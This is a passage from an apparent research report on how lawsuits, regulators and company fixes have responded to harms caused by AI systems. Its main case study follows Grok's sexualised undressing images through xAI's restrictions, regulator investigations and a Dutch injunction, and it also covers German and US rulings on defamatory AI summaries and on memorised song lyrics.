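*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to counting behavioural fixes. It used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the responses to 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, another public repository. Legal action followed 176 incidents, and victims received compensation in 65. The system's design changed in 112, content was removed or a product recalled in 121, and a product or feature was discontinued in 47. On a sample that people had also coded, GPT-4 Turbo identified the type of response correctly 87 percent of the time.

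AI companies carried out 109 of the 112 design changes, but courts may have ordered some of these, since a company under a court order would also have to make the change itself. Xiao and colleagues add that cases begun by regulators were far more likely to bring concrete consequences than private ones. Part of that gap reflects how the categories are defined, because regulators and other government bodies imposed 101 of the 114 recorded penalties and private claimants cannot impose fines. The totals count each response separately, so they don't show how many of the 112 design changes followed one of the 176 legal actions.

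Popchanovska and colleagues warn that a reported change may not have happened. Even a real change may not last. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) followed 43 disputes in which people challenged an AI system through lawsuits, complaints or protests. Success was often partial or reversible, and it took continued pressure to make institutions carry out what they had conceded. The study covers disputes chosen because they were well documented, so it shows how gains are lost but can't be used to estimate how often.

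### Counts of lawsuits

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI lawsuits by the remedies claimants sought and obtained. The existing collections are sizeable, but they group cases in other ways.

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, analysed 559 US federal court opinions by topic, technology and type of party. In 217, AI was only a tool in the legal process, typically because someone had filed a document written by a chatbot. Of the remaining 342, 22 (6 percent) concerned discrimination, compared with 15 percent of incidents in the AI Incident Database. Yu and Hutson suggest that claimants struggle to prove discriminatory intent inside an opaque system, and that injuries spread over many people are hard to combine into one case. This fits Shavell's account of who escapes being sued. Many other claims failed before a judge considered what the AI had done, because the claimant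 could not show a concrete injury or had agreed to arbitration, or because a statute gave online platforms immunity.

*Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) gathered 500 court and administrative cases from 39 jurisdictions and classified them by issue, authority and year. The largest group, 92 cases, concerned the legal profession's own use of AI. George Washington University's *DAIL*, a database of AI litigation, follows cases from the first complaint, so it can include suits that settle without a published decision. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) counted 411 cases in *DAIL* after removing duplicates.

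Specialist trackers show that lawsuits against AI companies are spread unevenly across kinds of harm. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026) listed 139 copyright suits at the end of August 2026, including those settled wholly or in part. The same website's *tracker of tort lawsuits v ai companies* (2025) listed only six product-liability and six defamation suits by November 2025. The dates differ, and the website asked readers to report omissions from the tort list, but the gap is still large. Copyright owners tend to be businesses that know their rights and can afford lawyers.

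Law firms' trackers can give more detail about individual cases but still omit the result. For example, Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* records that a German campaign group applied in Hamburg for a preliminary injunction over a false statement by Grok about the group's funding. It does not record whether the court granted the injunction or whether Grok stopped repeating the claim.

Filling such gaps would take a lot of work. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that most AI litigation has not reached final judgment, and that many disputes over access to evidence appear only in interim orders in poorly indexed court files. Preliminary injunctions are interim orders too, so a researcher counting them might have to search the files case by case, and would then still have to test the products.

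## Grok's undressing images: one fault before the company, regulators and a court

Reporters and campaigners tested Grok more than once during the dispute over its undressing images. The dispute also allows a nearly direct comparison of ways to correct a deployed model. Within three months, xAI restricted Grok, regulators in several countries opened cases, some governments blocked it, and a Dutch court issued an injunction, all over the same kind of output. The comparison is imperfect because these actions happened almost at once and nobody measured Grok's output at regular intervals.

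### The first eleven days

People could use Grok through an app, a website, a chat page inside X, and @grok, a public account on X that answered users' posts. Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk, who controls xAI and X, announced that X users could also have Grok edit pictures on the platform. Grok began undressing people in pictures at users' request, for instance by putting women in transparent bikinis, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*.

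The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made and posted to X about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute. Of these, an estimated 23,338 appeared to depict children. The centre's researchers examined a sample of images and scaled up the results, so the figure for children is less exact than it looks. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 child abuse images, but an estimate from a sample is not a minimum. The estimate excludes pictures that users made on the app or website and never posted to X. It also counts sexualised images in general, and a picture alone seldom shows whether the person in it consented.

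xAI was poorly staffed for a problem of this size. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, while an estimated 83.5 million people used Grok each month in the last quarter of the year.

The table gives the main steps up to the court order. Most of the dates come from the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026).

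| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X | Announces image editing with Grok |
| 4 January 2026 | xAI | Strengthens filters against sexualised images of children |
| 9 January | xAI | Limits image generation to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Opens an investigation of X |
| 14 January | X | Announces a block on using @grok to put real people into revealing clothing |
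| 20 January | xAI | Has similar limits in place on Grok's website and its chat page on X |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opens an investigation of X |
| 4 February | Offlimits | Sends a demand letter |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Announces an inquiry into X |
| 19 February | Offlimits | Applies to the Amsterdam court |
| 12 March | Amsterdam court | Holds the hearing |
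| 26 March | Amsterdam court | Issues the order |

The companies' lawyers supplied the details of the 4 and 20 January measures. As far as the companies described them, all four January measures were access limits or filters, the cheap kinds of change that economic theory predicts, and none involved retraining Grok.

On 16 January, two days after X announced its block, The Guardian reported that it had still been able to use Grok to turn photographs of real, fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. It had also posted such material on X, where anyone with an account could watch it within seconds.

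Another group of reporters tested Grok after X announced its curbs. Grok's public account was no longer producing "the same flood of sexualized imagery", according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, but Grok still made such images on request, even when the reporters warned that the subjects did not consent. The article presents the curbs as new, so the test probably dates from January or February. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) attributed what seems to be the same finding to Reuters without dating it, so readers could easily mistake it for an October test.

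### The regulators' cases

Ofcom opened its investigation two weeks after Musk announced the editing feature. When X announced its block, Ofcom (2026) called it "a welcome development" but kept the case open. On 3 February it decided that xAI lay outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom can therefore pursue X over Grok on the platform, but not xAI, which trains Grok and maintains its safeguards.

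Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site. It must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. By 14 October, nine months into the case, Ofcom had not issued one. That day it narrowed the investigation to X's handling of illegal content and complaints, and promised another update before the end of the year.

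Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without passing an age check, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted its investigation, although The News International presented the October update as disclosing new restrictions on Grok. The episode is still good evidence that a regulator with access to internal information can find a fault and get it corrected without a formal decision.

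The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, as the Digital Services Act requires. X had published three yearly risk reports under the Act, but none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. The Commission had still not decided the case on 3 December, 311 days after opening it. Vergnolle also describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the Act. This pressure might explain some of the delay, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

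Data protection authorities also started cases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), which leads on X for the whole EU, is investigating the apparent creation and publication of intimate images of Europeans, including children. It could fine X up to 4 percent of its global turnover. According to *Ireland now also investigating X over Grok made sexual images*, the commission had been in contact with X for several weeks before it opened the inquiry, and the British data protection regulator began its investigation on 3 February. Neither authority appears to have announced a result by December.

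Canada's privacy commissioner got further, publishing preliminary findings around June. The commissioner found that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in adequate safeguards from the start, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that xAI's new restrictions worked.

By mid-February Indonesia and Malaysia had banned Grok and French criminal investigators had raided X's offices in Paris, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok's Sexualised AI Deepfakes*. The Philippines also banned Grok, then lifted the ban after "corrective actions", according to the headline of a news report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. A government can offer to lift a ban in exchange for a fix. The headline doesn't describe the fix, and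 no test results accompany it.

### The evidence before the Amsterdam judge

Offlimits wrote to xAI and two X companies on 4 February and demanded that they stop generating and spreading child abuse images and undressing images of real people. It received no answer until 6 March, after it had served its summons. The companies' lawyers then wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted either kind of image, and invited Offlimits to a meeting.

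At the meeting on 9 March, Offlimits said that its own tests had shown the opposite but gave no details. It then tested Grok again, supplying a photograph of a real man and asking for a video of him undressing as slowly as possible. Grok made the video without checking that he had consented. It also made a sexualised image of a fictional girl who Offlimits claimed was about 14. Offlimits sent its examples to the other side on 11 March, the day before the hearing, and wrote that both free and paid accounts could still produce illegal images. This suggests that the January limit to paying users did not cover every way of accessing Grok.

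The companies told the court that they shared Offlimits' aims and had already taken effective measures. They said users could no longer get child abuse images out of Grok, but also argued that a complete guarantee was technically impossible. The judge pointed out that these positions conflict, and asked why the measures of 4 and 20 January covered the website and the chat page on X but apparently not the app.

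The companies had tried Offlimits' prompts themselves and reported that the chat page on X refused them. The judge found this insufficient, and there are technical reasons to agree. A model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time, and a refusal on X is not evidence that the app would also refuse. Engineers could also have blocked those particular prompts after Offlimits disclosed them. The companies were certain that prompts mentioning a child's age would fail, but they had not tried any because the law forbids it. The judge thought this was inconsistent.

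The judge also held the denial against the companies, reasoning that they had made it on the day of the successful test. But the judgment's own statement of facts dates the denial letter to 6 March, three days earlier. This error matters little, because the companies were still defending the same position at the hearing.

This evidence established that Grok could still produce an undressing video in March, but it could not show how often. Offlimits did not need to prove a rate, because in summary proceedings it only had to raise reasonable doubt about the safeguards, and one video of one man was enough. The companies argued that complete prevention is impossible. That may well be true, but it did not help them, because they had also insisted that the problem was solved. The judge added that if they made such images impossible, as they claimed, they would never owe a penalty.

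The two kinds of image needed different legal grounds. An undressing image of a real person involves that person's data, so Offlimits could rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. An invented child has no personal data, so for those images the judge relied on Dutch tort law, which treats conduct as unlawful if it breaches unwritten standards of proper social behaviour. The judge left open whether the picture of the girl was illegal, because the test had already raised doubt about the safeguards.

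### What each company had to do

Offlimits had sued three companies, and the judge gave each its own prohibition.

| Company | What it may not do |
|---|---|
| xAI | Generate or distribute sexual images that wholly or partly undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent |
| xAI | Produce, distribute, offer, publicly display or possess in the Netherlands generated sexual images that count as child pornography under Dutch law |
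| X Corp., which runs X outside Europe | Offer Grok on X while Grok breaks the ban on undressing images |
| X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs X in the European Economic Area and Britain | Offer Grok on X while Grok breaks either ban |

X Corp.'s prohibition is narrower because the judge found that a Dutch court has no jurisdiction over images of invented people that circulate abroad. An undressing image of a Dutch resident, by contrast, causes harm in the Netherlands wherever somebody posts it.

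All three companies, not only xAI, must confirm compliance in writing. Each also faces its own daily penalty, capped at €10 million, so together they could owe up to €30 million. Some accounts, including the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, mention only one €10 million cap. Offlimits had asked for the daily amount, and the judge added the caps.

The daily penalty covers the letters as well as the images, so a company that stopped every forbidden image but never wrote to Offlimits would still owe the money. A missing letter is much easier to prove than a hidden fault in a filter. But the judgment sets no deadline for the letters and doesn't specify how much technical detail they must contain, so a company could argue that a vague letter is enough. The judgment took effect immediately, without the time for testing that Lemley and Casey recommend.

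The court granted nearly everything Offlimits asked for, though Offlimits (2026) announced that it had granted all its claims. Offlimits had requested a ban on undressing people without their consent, "in any event" where they live in the Netherlands. The judge dropped "in any event" and restricted the ban to Dutch residents. The court's summary in Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026) has the same limit. In *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents* (Brandstätter, 2026), Offlimits nonetheless said that X would in practice have to disable the function everywhere.

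The court also ordered the companies to pay €2,226.57 toward Offlimits' legal costs. Courts usually set these awards from a fixed scale, so the sum probably covers only a small part of what the case cost.

### What happened after the order

Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that xAI's Dutch lawyer referred questions to the company on the day of the judgment, and that xAI did not comment. As of December 2026, there is no public sign of an appeal, a confirmation letter or a claim for penalties. This is weak evidence that xAI complied, because lawyers' letters normally stay private and Offlimits may not have kept testing Grok. If Grok had broken the ban every day, the penalties would have reached their cap in early July.

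In June the magazine WIRED reported on Grok again, finding dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women and a member of Congress on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly. InternetUA adds that users replaced direct requests with indirect descriptions, and that some of the images disappeared after WIRED asked about them.

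This is the most substantial evidence about Grok after the order, and it suggests that the safeguards still failed at times. But WIRED looked at images on the site and did not repeat Offlimits' test, and some of the images may have been older than the order. They also would not necessarily breach it, because the ban on undressing images protects people who live in the Netherlands, and the people named in the two accounts, the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the writer Ashley St. Clair, are Americans.

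xAI also makes the filtering harder by allowing some sexual content. Musk has said that Grok may show nudity of the kind found in R-rated films. If Grok refused all nudity, a fairly crude filter might do. As things are, the software has to distinguish an invented adult from a real one, and it has no means of knowing whether a real one agreed.

On 1 October, the Guardian tested how four AI assistants handle requests to remove clothing. According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), Grok removed the hijab from an AI-generated image of a woman but refused to remove her dress. It then offered a "less explicit version", which might have shown her in underwear. Because this was a single conversation about an invented person, the refusal is only mildly encouraging and the offer only mildly worrying, and neither shows whether xAI was obeying the Dutch order.

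Nobody appears to have published a test that ran the same prompts on the same Grok services before and after 26 March, so how far the order reduced the residual rate of undressing images is unknown.

Other claimants have continued their cases. St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January over sexual deepfakes. One of WIRED's examples in June concerned her, so five months of litigation had evidently not fixed the problem even for her. Vergnolle notes that US complaints also accuse the company of failing to install "industry-standard guardrails" and of training Grok on child abuse images.

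In May SpaceX, xAI's parent company, told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million (about €460 million) for legal complaints, about fifteen times the most that all three companies could owe in penalties under the Amsterdam order. Clubic treats the whole sum as the legal risk from Grok, while InternetUA describes it as covering current complaints, including those about Grok. If xAI improved its filters in the spring or summer, it had reasons to do so besides the Amsterdam order.

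xAI has meanwhile gone to court itself, to overturn a Minnesota law against AI-generated fake nudes, the first of its kind in the United States. A federal judge left the law in force while the constitutional case continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026). A company can dislike fake nudes and still object to how a particular law bans them. All the same, the suit fits awkwardly with what the companies told the Amsterdam judge about sharing Offlimits' aims.

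### How much changed before the court acted

The largest documented change is that Grok's public account stopped posting sexualised images in large numbers, and the evidence suggests this happened in January. The companies' four known restrictions were all in place by 20 January, two weeks before Offlimits sent its first letter.

Public anger, backed by pressure from regulators, most likely prompted these restrictions, but the record doesn't show how much each contributed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate describes the limit to paying users as a response to "widespread condemnation", and it came three days before Ofcom opened its case and more than two weeks before the Commission did. The block on revealing clothing came two days after Ofcom acted. Ofcom's investigation may have prompted it, or the press may just have been pursuing both X and Ofcom that week. The official opening dates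 also understate the regulators' role, because at least one of them, the Irish commission, was in contact with X before it opened its inquiry.

The injunction dealt with requests that still got through after the filters were in place. The court issued a binding order 50 days after Offlimits' letter, while Ofcom and the Commission had reached no decision after nine and ten months respectively. The court also bound xAI directly, which Ofcom could not do. The lawsuit also made the companies respond. They had ignored the demand letter, but after Offlimits sued, they described their safeguards, tried its prompts and offered to add measures if it told them how it had got round the existing ones.

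No published evidence shows whether they then closed the gap. Grok's refusal in October is consistent with the order having worked, but the January filters alone could also explain it, since xAI built them to stop such requests. WIRED's findings in June are some evidence against a thorough fix. Ofcom may have the missing evidence of how Grok behaved just before the order, which could be compared with its later behavior. It planned to audit Grok on X in February and March, with researchers using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, but its October update includes no results.

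## Orders against particular false statements, protected works and agent actions

The Amsterdam ban covers a category of images, so xAI's software has to recognise every new picture that falls into it. Other claimants have sought much narrower orders, such as ones to stop a single false allegation, the use of lyrics from nine songs, or one program's visits to one shop. Economic theory predicts that narrow orders will lead to precise fixes, because the company knows exactly what to prevent. Courts have granted several such orders, but in most of the cases nobody has published a test of the product afterwards.

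### One false claim about Campact

On 6 August 2025, Grok answered a German user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, with the comment that a high share of its money came from the federal budget. Campact is actually funded by private donations. According to Hogan Lovells, Campact learned of the claim because the exchange was public. It would probably never have heard of the claim if Grok had given the same answer in a private chat.

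The Hamburg regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) issued a preliminary injunction on 23 September without a hearing. xAI had a chance to respond in writing but offered no evidence for the claim. The judges did not accept that readers discount a statement because a machine wrote it. Grok's posts describe its answers as based on facts, which makes readers more likely to believe them. xAI runs the account and presents the posts there, so it is responsible for them. Each breach of the injunction can cost it up to €250,000.

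xAI therefore had to take down the August post, which was still online when the court decided, and keep Grok from repeating the allegation. The only published check comes from heise online's *LG Hamburg*. On a Friday after the order, its journalists asked Grok whether taxes fund Campact, and Grok correctly answered that they do not. When they asked about the injunction, Grok confirmed it and wrote that it adjusts its responses to comply with the law.

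That last remark is very weak evidence of a fix, since a chatbot can produce such a sentence whether or not an engineer has changed anything. Grok had information about the injunction, so it may have been drawing on news reports about the case, which would also have supplied the truth about Campact's funding. One correct answer is consistent with a new filter, a new line in the system prompt, or no fix at all. xAI's obligation was also only to Campact. The same post made claims about four other organisations, but none of them was a party to the case.

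### Google as the author of its summaries

The Munich dispute began with Google's autocomplete, which suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to searches for the publishers' online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and tied the publishers to subscription traps and dubious firms. Munich Regional Court I found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those firms. The source the overview cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

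A search engine is normally not liable for other people's web pages until somebody reports an obvious violation. Google asked for the same protection here, and the judges refused. They reasoned that Google's software had written a new text, arranged it under its own headings and added advice to readers. The text contained allegations that appeared in none of its sources. Google alone controls the software, and it can compare a summary with the underlying web pages without contacting their owners. The websites had never made those allegations, so the publishers would have had nobody to sue over them if Google were not responsible.

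Google argued that informed users know they should check an AI summary against its links. The judges compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. They added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if readers had to verify every answer. They also considered a milder rule, under which Google would have to check a summary only after a complaint, but they did not need to decide on it because the publishers had complained. If higher courts adopt that rule, Google could wait for each injured person to complain before correcting its summaries about that person.

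Four days later, a Berlin court sided with Google in a dispute over AI Overviews that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats the two rulings as markedly different views of what a search engine does. It prefers the Berlin view and warns that liability for every generated answer would encourage Google to suppress too much. But SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) points out that the rulings need not conflict, which seems the better reading. The Berlin judges had to decide whether Google was using a trademark in its own advertising. Each statement in the Berlin overviews also matched a linked search result, whereas the Munich overview contained accusations that Google's software had made up.

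### How the Munich text changed

The publishers saved false overviews on 20 and 26 January 2026, and their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process the complaint at that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February the search produced another overview, worded differently but similar in its main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

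Before the hearing on 23 April, the overview changed to tell readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. This is about as good as a behavioural fix gets, because it removed the false allegation and gave users a correct and useful answer. The injunction did not cause the change, which came before the judgment. Google credited a revision "via machine learning", which leaves open whether an employee acted on the complaint or the system changed through routine updates. The complaint probably played some part, since the new text addressed the publishers' objection so exactly.

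The judges imposed a ban on Google despite the improvement, because they still saw a risk of repetition. The search of 10 February supports their view, because a text that changes without anyone rewriting it can also change back.

Google also called the application too vague because it named no search terms. The judges replied that the statements, together with the screenshots, showed clearly enough what Google must not publish. This makes compliance considerably harder than if the ban had applied to only one query. Google could then have obeyed by showing no overview whenever somebody typed the shop's name and "scam". Under the actual order, the allegations must also not appear when somebody asks whether the shop is reliable.

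The ban also covers only eight statements about the first publisher and seven about the second. The judges refused to ban two others. One was that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, which was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true. The other was that they sold subscriptions unethically. That statement appeared in neither overview, and the judges would not forbid a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

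Google wanted any ban limited to Germany. The judges refused because the EU regulation that gave them jurisdiction over a cross-border dispute also obliges other member states to recognise their ruling. They did not discuss countries outside the EU. A worldwide ban is possible in principle, since the EU Court of Justice held in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019) that EU law on online services does not rule one out, but enforcing a judgment abroad is a separate difficulty. Xpert.Digital quotes a response, apparently from Google, announcing an appeal.

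### The same accusation in different words

A defendant in Germany cannot escape an injunction by changing a few words. Under the *Kerntheorie*, or same-core doctrine, a ban covers the conduct the court examined and any variation that keeps its characteristic features. For example, Google may not assert that the first publisher lures customers into subscription traps. That ban would also cover "Readers find themselves paying for magazines they never knowingly ordered", which makes the same accusation in almost entirely different words, but not "The magazines often arrive late", which makes a different accusation.

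The doctrine closes a loophole in orders against newspapers, but it covers nearly every likely breach by a chatbot or an AI Overview, because the software rewords its answer each time. A filter for the forbidden sentence would catch very little. Google would need a program that judges the meaning of each overview about the publishers before anybody sees it. It could instead switch off overviews for their names, which would be cheaper and more reliable, but users would also lose the correct version.

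The doctrine covers only variations that the court in effect already judged in the original case. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, refused to extend a ban on one photograph of a person to similar photographs, because courts must weigh privacy against press freedom separately for each publication.

Opinions raise much the same difficulty. The Munich judges classed some of the accusations, including the one about subscription traps, as opinions and banned them because no true facts supported them. Suppose a later overview reports that "some customers describe the subscriptions as a trap" and links to genuine reviews that do so. Lawyers would disagree over whether this repeats the banned accusation in other words or is a fair report with a new factual basis. Google's software would have to make that distinction in about a second for every search.

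A German court can fine a company for breaking such a ban only if the company was at fault. If one reworded accusation gets past a carefully built and tested filter, Google could argue that it did everything it reasonably could. The fault requirement partly answers the worry that an absolute ban leaves a company in breach every day, however good its fix. It also shifts the dispute from whether the accusation appeared to how well Google built its filter, and Google holds the evidence about that.

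### A clinic's chatbot

Companies that merely use a chatbot can face the same kind of order. A German medical practice let patients book appointments and ask questions through a chatbot on its website. The chatbot told users that the practice's two doctors held titles they did not have, including specialist in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm banned the statements as misleading commercial conduct, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The court held that the practice would be responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data.

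A medical practice is unlikely to be able to retrain a language model, which is the problem Lemley and Casey foresaw for businesses that buy a system from somebody else. It would be easier for this practice to give the chatbot a fixed answer about the doctors' qualifications, restrict it to appointments or take it off the website. There is no public account of which, if any, it chose. The order protects anybody who consults this one chatbot. Its wider effect depends on the Federal Court of Justice, because the Hamm judges allowed an appeal and their ruling was not final in June. If the ruling stands, every business in Germany with a website chatbot will have a reason to check what the chatbot tells customers about its staff.

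### Why American claimants mostly ask for money

A comparable order is much harder to get under American law. Courts treat a ban on future speech as a prior restraint, which they presume violates the First Amendment. A preliminary injunction is especially hard to justify because the statement has not yet been proved false. The quick procedure that Campact used in Hamburg is therefore practically unavailable to most defamation claimants in the United States.

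Whether a court can forbid someone to repeat a statement found defamatory after a full trial depends on the state. The California Supreme Court accepted such a ban in *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007). In *Kinney v. Barnes* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court would let a court order someone to delete a defamatory statement from a website, but not forbid them to make it again. The Texas rule would give almost no help against a chatbot, because the danger is that it will repeat the statement. Courts have also not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

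The best-known decision concerns an answer ChatGPT gave a journalist in 2023, which falsely stated that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for damages, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT carried warnings about mistakes, and Walters could prove neither fault nor loss. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction. The judgment required no change to ChatGPT and gave OpenAI some reason to think its warnings were enough.

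Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, got further by settling. Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. By his account, Meta responded to complaints by making the written chatbot decline questions about him, while the voice version kept making false claims. One would expect this from a filter in one part of a product. Starbuck sued in April 2025 and settled in August, becoming an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. His future work may benefit other people, but it is hard to connect with any particular answer. In October 2025 he sued Google over other false accusations and asked for at least $15 million.

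Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a complaint much like that of the Munich publishers. Google's AI Overview stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, and the software apparently attributed their conduct to Wolf River. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 for more than $100 million in lost business, and the parties spent part of the first year disputing whether a state or federal court should hear the case. Google has said that it fixed the error quickly after learning of it.

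The Munich publishers got a binding order less than four months after their first letter, but no damages. Wolf River may win a large award if a jury believes its account. That would give Google a reason to make its summaries more accurate for everybody, but would not oblige it to change anything. Among the defamation cases, only the German ones have produced an order about what a chatbot or search summary may state.

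### Nine song lyrics inside a model

A model that recites a song has usually learned the words in training, whereas it may invent a false allegation afresh each time. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and publishers, found that ChatGPT would recite well-known German lyrics. GEMA's lawyers typed simple questions such as "What are the words of" followed by a title. ChatGPT was not searching the web, so the words had to come from the model. OpenAI complained that GEMA had provoked the results, partly by setting up custom versions of ChatGPT as experts on song lyrics.

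On 11 November 2025, the Munich court ruled largely for GEMA. The full German text, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), contains two bans. OpenAI may not reproduce nine lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, in whole, in part or in altered form. It also may not reproduce them inside its language models, as happened in GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

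The first ban calls for a sensitive output filter. ChatGPT got the first four lines of Herbert Grönemeyer's song "Männer" right and invented others, and the judges held that the fifteen words in those four lines were enough for an infringement. They expected OpenAI to judge for itself which other fragments and variations the ban covers, because GEMA should not have to bring a new lawsuit for each one.

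A filter cannot satisfy the second ban because the judges treated the memorised lyrics in the model's weights as a copy, even if no user ever sees them. OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the weights or replace the model. The company told the court that "unlearning" particular content was impossible with current methods, a technical claim that needs its own evidence. It also warned that it might have to shut ChatGPT down in Germany. The judges were not persuaded, noting that other companies offer similar models and that OpenAI could avoid the ban by taking out a licence.

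A licence would make the copies lawful but leave ChatGPT's behaviour unchanged. OpenAI argued that GEMA really wanted a licence, and that a royalty collector has no genuine interest in stopping ChatGPT from reproducing lyrics. GEMA denied that it was trying to impose a particular licensing model. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the judges protected the lyrics with a property rule, and the high cost of changing a model strengthens GEMA's position in any negotiation over the price. The case may well end with payments that benefit songwriters rather than a change to the model.

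OpenAI asked for at least six months to comply because of the development work involved, but the court gave it no time. GEMA's warning letter had arrived on 6 November 2024, so OpenAI had known about the problem for over a year. It estimated that training a new model would take six months, and it could have done so while the case was going on. In effect, the judges counted the time for compliance from the date of the letter. Under this reasoning, a company would have to begin an expensive retraining while it is still contesting the claim.

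The judgment is under appeal, but GEMA can enforce each ban in the meantime if it posts €200,000 as security. OpenAI had asked for a much larger sum, based on the profit it would lose over the roughly eighteen months until the appeal hearing. The judges said that six months was the right period and that OpenAI had not properly documented the loss.

Part of the dispute was out of date by the time of the judgment. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025 and introduced GPT-5 that August, three months before the ruling. The ban applies to language models in general and uses the two older ones as examples, so a new model that has memorised the lyrics would also violate it. Detecting a violation would require testing, and no published test shows whether ChatGPT still recites the nine songs. Few rightsholders benefit immediately, since the decision, as Meese (2025) notes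 in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, concerns only those nine lyrics.

GEMA won again at the end of July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. The ban covers outputs that closely imitate six songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. They include "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). The same Munich court compared a model's memory of a song to an MP3 file, which also discards detail but still contains the recording. It found infringement in the training, the model and the output, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). This departed from an English ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. GEMA's two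 wins cover fourteen songs at most, since "Atemlos" is in both cases, so it could hardly protect its whole repertoire song by song. Its lawsuits make more sense as a way to establish that AI companies need its permission.

### Filters by agreement and by court order

American music publishers obtained a broader safeguard without a ruling on whether Anthropic had broken the law. Concord and other publishers sued the company in October 2023 because its chatbot Claude reproduced their lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction, and in January 2025 the judge approved an agreement on part of that request. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to future models. If the publishers find that the guardrails fail, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and reply in writing.

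This case deals with durability more directly than any other in the group. The agreement continues to apply when Anthropic replaces one model with the next, and it creates a routine for reporting failures without a new lawsuit. Its enforcement terms are weaker, since it sets no residual failure rate that Anthropic must achieve and lets Anthropic answer a complaint by stating that it will not address the problem. The agreement also required little that was new, because the guardrails already existed, but it kept Anthropic from quietly dropping them.

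In March 2025 the judge refused the publishers' other request, to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics, because they had not shown irreparable harm and had not clearly defined which songs the ban would cover. The publishers had asked for protection for a large and growing catalogue and got only a filter. In Munich, by contrast, GEMA named nine lyrics and won an order that covers the model itself.

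In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court in China ordered a company to improve the filtering on its website, which generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. The company had added a keyword filter during the lawsuit, but related words still brought up the character. The court required the company to ensure that people who type ordinary prompts connected with Ultraman do not get pictures substantially similar to the original. The company also had to pay 10,000 yuan (about €1,300).

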